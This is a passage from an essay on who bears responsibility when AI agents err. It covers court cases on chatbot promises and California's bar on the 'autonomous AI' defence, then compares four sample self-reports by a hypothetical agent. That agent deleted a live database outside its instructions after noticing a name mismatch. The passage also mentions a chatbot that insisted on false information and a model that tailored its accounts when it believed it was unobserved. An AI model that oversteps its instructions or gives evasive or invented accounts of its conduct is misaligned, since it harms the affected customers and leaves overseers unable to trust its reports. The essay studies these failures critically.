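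A Chinese case shows how little an AI's acceptance of responsibility may be worth. A chatbot gave a user called Liang false information about a university campus, then insisted it was right. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000*, it wrote, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

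CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the court gave the promise no legal effect because an AI has no civil status of its own and nothing showed that the company had intended to make the promise through it. The court also found that the company had taken reasonable care and that Liang had suffered no actual harm. Rivers had found the opposite on both points, so the two decisions conflict less than their results suggest, and neither held the AI itself liable.

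American courts had not decided a similar case by mid-June 2026, according to DLA Piper. In July, a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over statements by Google's AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Senate committee that considered the bill knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about other parties' fault, but the final law expressly allows such evidence.

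A developer with a lawsuit in mind would gain more from an agent that points to other people's mistakes than from one that apologises. In California, a statement from the agent such as "I alone decided to delete the database" cannot excuse the developer. But "The engineer gave me access to the live database" might reduce the developer's share of responsibility if a court found that the engineer's company had been careless.

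### What different readers need

A person harmed by a failure, such as a customer whose orders have disappeared in the deleted-database example, wants to know what is gone, whether it can be recovered and which company to contact. A long list of causes could look evasive. The opening sentences also have to be accurate on their own. The Munich court held that casual readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, even if they could have checked it. An agent should not open with "the hosting company's system deleted your data" and explain its own part four paragraphs later.

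The engineer needs much more detail, such as the exact command, the order of events and what the agent had read before it acted. The engineer cares about fault mainly as a guide to what to change.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost of chatbot errors. An insurer would want to know when the backups failed, whether the policy required working backups and who else might owe part of the loss. It may also want fault divided into percentages, but it has a financial interest in what those percentages are.

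A court needs evidence it can test and may be suspicious when evidence is missing. In the Air Canada case, Moffatt said the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. Air Canada was best placed to know the fare but produced no evidence of it, so Rivers inferred that the airline had none that would help its case and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court might draw a similar inference against a company that keeps its agent's apology but loses the log.

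No single summary can suit all these readers, so the agent could write one for each, based on the same record. No summary should contradict that record or omit a fact that would change the reader's view of who did what, so all of them would have to include the mismatched name. It's important to check the summaries against the record because models can adjust their accounts to the audience, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it thought its answers were private.

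Engineers may also speak less freely for a shared record if a claimant's lawyer can read what they said. Companies could share the record of the agent's actions with everyone and keep staff interviews separate. But unless the interviews had legal protection like that for NTSB reports, a court might still order companies to hand them over.

### Four sample self-reports

The agent in the deleted-database example might write the following report if it copied comparative fault:

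> I was 40% responsible for the loss of the live database. The engineer's company was 40% responsible because of the credential and the failed backups. The hosting company was 20% responsible because its delete command had no confirmation step.

A reader can't tell what the agent compared or how wrong the figures might be. The report also omits the warning the agent noticed. The agent's 40% share comes to $80,000, which the agent cannot owe, and the report doesn't name anyone who would pay instead.

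Using contributing factors, the agent might write:

> Four factors contributed to the loss. The credential for test work also gave access to the live database. I deleted a database whose name did not match the request. The delete command had no confirmation step. Backups had been failing for nine days without anyone noticing.

This is more useful to the engineer, but it hides whether the agent should have stopped. It also presents all four facts with equal confidence, though the agent knows about the backups only because somebody told it.

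A blameless version might explain how the situation looked to the agent:

> I was cleaning up an old test database. I saw that the name did not match the request, but I took it for an outdated label, so deleting the database seemed to fit the task. The hosting company's system ran the command immediately. A confirmation step would have given me a chance to check.

This is the easiest to sympathise with and perhaps the most misleading. The example doesn't establish that the agent took the name for an outdated label. The agent may have produced this reason afterwards because the format requires one. The last sentence also suggests that the agent had no chance to check, but it could have asked.

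The fourth version combines acts, knowledge, the difference they made, breach and uncertainty:

> I deleted the live database while cleaning up an old test database. I did not ask the engineer first, though the log shows I had noted that the name did not match the request. The database would have survived if I had asked and waited for an answer, if the credential had opened only the test database, or if the delete command had included a confirmation step. The company has told me that its backups had been failing for nine days. Working backups would have reduced the loss. The request covered only the test database, so I acted outside my instructions. I do not have the contracts or policies needed to judge whether anyone else broke a standard. The log does not show what I took the mismatch to mean, and any reason I gave now would be a guess. I do not know whether my developer had seen similar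 behaviour in tests. I cannot pay compensation or promise how later versions will behave, so the companies involved will have to settle those questions.

This is longer than the others, and a customer would need only a few sentences of it. It still hides some things:

| Self-report | What it hides | Who may benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | The method, the margin of error and the ignored warning | Any party whose share is too low |
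| Contributing factors | Whether the agent broke a standard | The agent's developer |
| Blameless | That the stated reason may be invented, and that the agent could have asked | The agent's developer |
| Combined | The shares, and why the agent tended to continue | Any party that gains from delay, and the agent's developer |

### Whether the fourth report only postpones the division

The fourth report contains no percentages, so it avoids false precision. It also states the agent's breach, which the second and third reports leave out, and it does not suggest that the agent could pay. But someone still has to pay the $200,000, and the report does not settle how much each company should contribute.

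Postponing that decision is reasonable if the next person to consider it will know more. A judge or arbitrator could read the hosting company's contract, learn what other hosts provide and obtain the developer's test results, none of which the agent has. Meanwhile, the engineer can restrict the credential and repair the backups without knowing anyone's share of the responsibility. But an injured customer may wait months for compensation, and if nobody ever makes the decision, the loss stays with whoever suffered it first.

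The report may also influence how people eventually divide responsibility. It describes one thing the agent could have done differently and three things other parties could have done differently, and a hurried reader might count these and assign each a quarter of the responsibility.

The choice of standard matters even more. The agent measured its conduct against the engineer's request and found a breach. If it had used a developer's guideline that let agents resolve small naming discrepancies on their own, it might truthfully have reported no breach. Audita's findings of culpability often reversed in the same way when Du and Chen changed only the standard. The agent should therefore state which standard it applied so that readers can try another, because a developer should not be able to clear its agent by writing a lenient rule.

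The agent also cannot explain why its training left it inclined to continue after a warning, or say whether its developer knew about this inclination. If readers treat the agent's report as complete, its admission of a breach may shield the developer from blame, however carefully the agent words it. The developer would have to write its own report, covering what it did before releasing the agent, what its tests had shown, what difference a safer design would have made, and which standards it failed to meet.
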